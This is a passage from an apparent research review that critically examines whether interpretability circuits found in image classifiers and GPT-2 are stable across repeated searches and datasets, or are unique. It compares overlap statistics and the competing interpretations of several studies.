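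*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built a fifth dataset, ImageNet-O, from images that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. No class is correct for these images, yet the full network scores 81% on them, the ordinary circuits 93% and the certified circuits 98%. The label counted as correct is presumably the class that each image gets mistaken for. If so, the certified circuits made this mistake more often than the full network did, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that certification removes spurious features and leaves the concept itself.

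### How much rediscovered circuits overlap

The guarantee covers one edit, but Anani and colleagues also tested replacing all the images. They extracted circuits from ImageNet photographs and from each of the other datasets, then measured the Jaccard overlap between the two circuits for each class. Certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap than ordinary ones, and their overlap varied less between classes, although on ImageNet-O it varied widely for both kinds.

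This result bears more directly on the original problem than the certificate does. Smaller circuits overlap less by chance, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Two random selections of 34% of the channels would overlap by 0.20, and two of 70% by 0.54. But some of the improvement follows automatically from certification, which discards borderline units, the ones most likely to differ between two searches.

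The researchers also repeated the procedure 40 times on the same images with different random deletions. The overlap averaged 0.973 and stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. This confirms that 1,000 runs are enough, but it doesn't show that certified circuits are more stable than ordinary ones. Ordinary circuits are found by ranking channels by their average score on a fixed set of images, which involves no randomness, so repeating that process would give an overlap of exactly 1.

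A more direct test would find a circuit from each of several separate sets of ordinary photographs. ImageNet has about 1,000 training images per class, enough for 20 separate sets of 50. If the 20 circuits for "crocodile" overlapped heavily, and much more than circuits for different classes do, they would reflect the class more than the sample. Hamblin and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they used a random split as a control, and the two resulting circuits overlapped heavily.

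### Different circuits for one behaviour

A search can be stable and still return only one of many equally good circuits. Suppose a network performs a task in ten steps and has two interchangeable channels for each step. The smallest sufficient circuits contain one channel from each pair, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ of them, and all perform the same ten steps. Two such circuits chosen at random share five channels on average, for an overlap of about 0.33, and some pairs share none. Among 20 random circuits, the chance that any channel appears in all of them is about 1 in 50,000. A search that always took the first channel of each pair would be perfectly stable but would never find the other 1,023 circuits.

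*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched the language model GPT-2 for circuits that determine which of two names should complete a sentence. After finding one circuit, the study searched again with a penalty on reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always ranked the right name higher. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the distinct connections in the two circuits, while two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 1.9%.

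Circuits differed even without the penalty. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points, the circuits had an average of 987 connections and were almost always right, but only 20 connections appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no single mechanism for the task, and that a discovered circuit is one of many valid versions.

Their evidence against a shared core is less clear. Requiring a connection to appear in all 20 circuits is a strict test, since one that appears in 90% of circuits has only a 12% chance of passing, and random circuits of this size would almost certainly have nothing in common. In the 20 searches with the penalty, the 11 connections common to every circuit were over 90% accurate by themselves, on a task where guessing gives 50%, and just three of them reached 86.7%. Removing those three from the circuits lowered average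 accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded them found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. Chen and colleagues respond that the three connections aren't essential, because searches on each of the task's two sentence patterns separately still found good circuits without them. That shows the model has alternatives, but the searches on the whole task had evidently all found some of the same important connections.

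The objective also affects how much circuits vary. With another discovery method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits for this task was 0.06 when circuits only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. Fewer circuits probably meet a stricter objective. If the same is true of image classifiers, subnetworks that only have to preserve the top class will be the hardest to reproduce.

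Bayat Makou and colleagues, who interpret such differences another way, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task of copying a word from earlier in the text. Some circuits came from inputs made of common words and others from inputs made of rarer ones. Two circuits from the same frequency group overlapped by 0.39 to 0.79 on average, depending on the model. Circuits from different groups overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 less, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency.

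The variation also made little difference to what the circuits did. Of the connections that appeared in only one group's circuits, just 1 to 2% were selected again in every repeat of the search. Adding them to a common core helped the other groups 81 to 97% as much as it helped the group they came from. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups gave at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

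The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to. The network with ten pairs of channels has many circuits if we count shared channels, but one mechanism if we compare what the channels do. Chen and colleagues mostly compare structure and accuracy, while Bayat Makou and colleagues also exchange activations between runs to compare the computations. But the two least similar circuits in GPT-2 also had their connections distributed differently across the layers, which suggests that they differed by more than swaps of equivalent parts.

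### Evidence from convolutional networks

There is less evidence about how much circuits vary in convolutional networks. The clearest example is the pair of subnetworks that Cao and colleagues found for one deer photograph. The two subnetworks contain different deer-head channels that seem to do the same job, so they look like one mechanism with interchangeable parts.

*Break It Down* (2023) found more agreement. It trained a ResNet-50 on a task with two components, "inside" and "number", and learned three masks for each. Masks for the same component overlapped much more than masks for different components, especially before the final fully connected layers. This would be expected if the masks reflect the task and not just chance differences between searches.

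The size of the difference is hard to interpret because the comparison between components used only the units shared by all three masks for each component. These sets are smaller than the individual masks, so they would overlap less by chance. The study also found that masks over networks with random weights can produce subnetworks that are better at the intended component than at the other. A mask can therefore look specialised even when the network has learned no mechanism for that component.

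A small convolutional network can contain several separate solutions. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020) trained one with 80 filters to classify three CIFAR-10 images at once, each with its own output. The three resulting subnetworks behaved like networks trained separately, but this depended on giving each output its own image. When the three outputs shared a single image, they relied on the same features and their predictions differed much less from one another. An ordinary classifier also has one input, so nothing comparable in its training favors independent solutions, although it may still contain many smaller redundancies.

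Cao and colleagues' penalty on the distance between datapaths could be adapted into a direct test. Reversing its sign for a single image would push that image's datapaths apart, much as Chen and colleagues did in GPT-2. This would show how little two subnetworks can share while still giving the same prediction.
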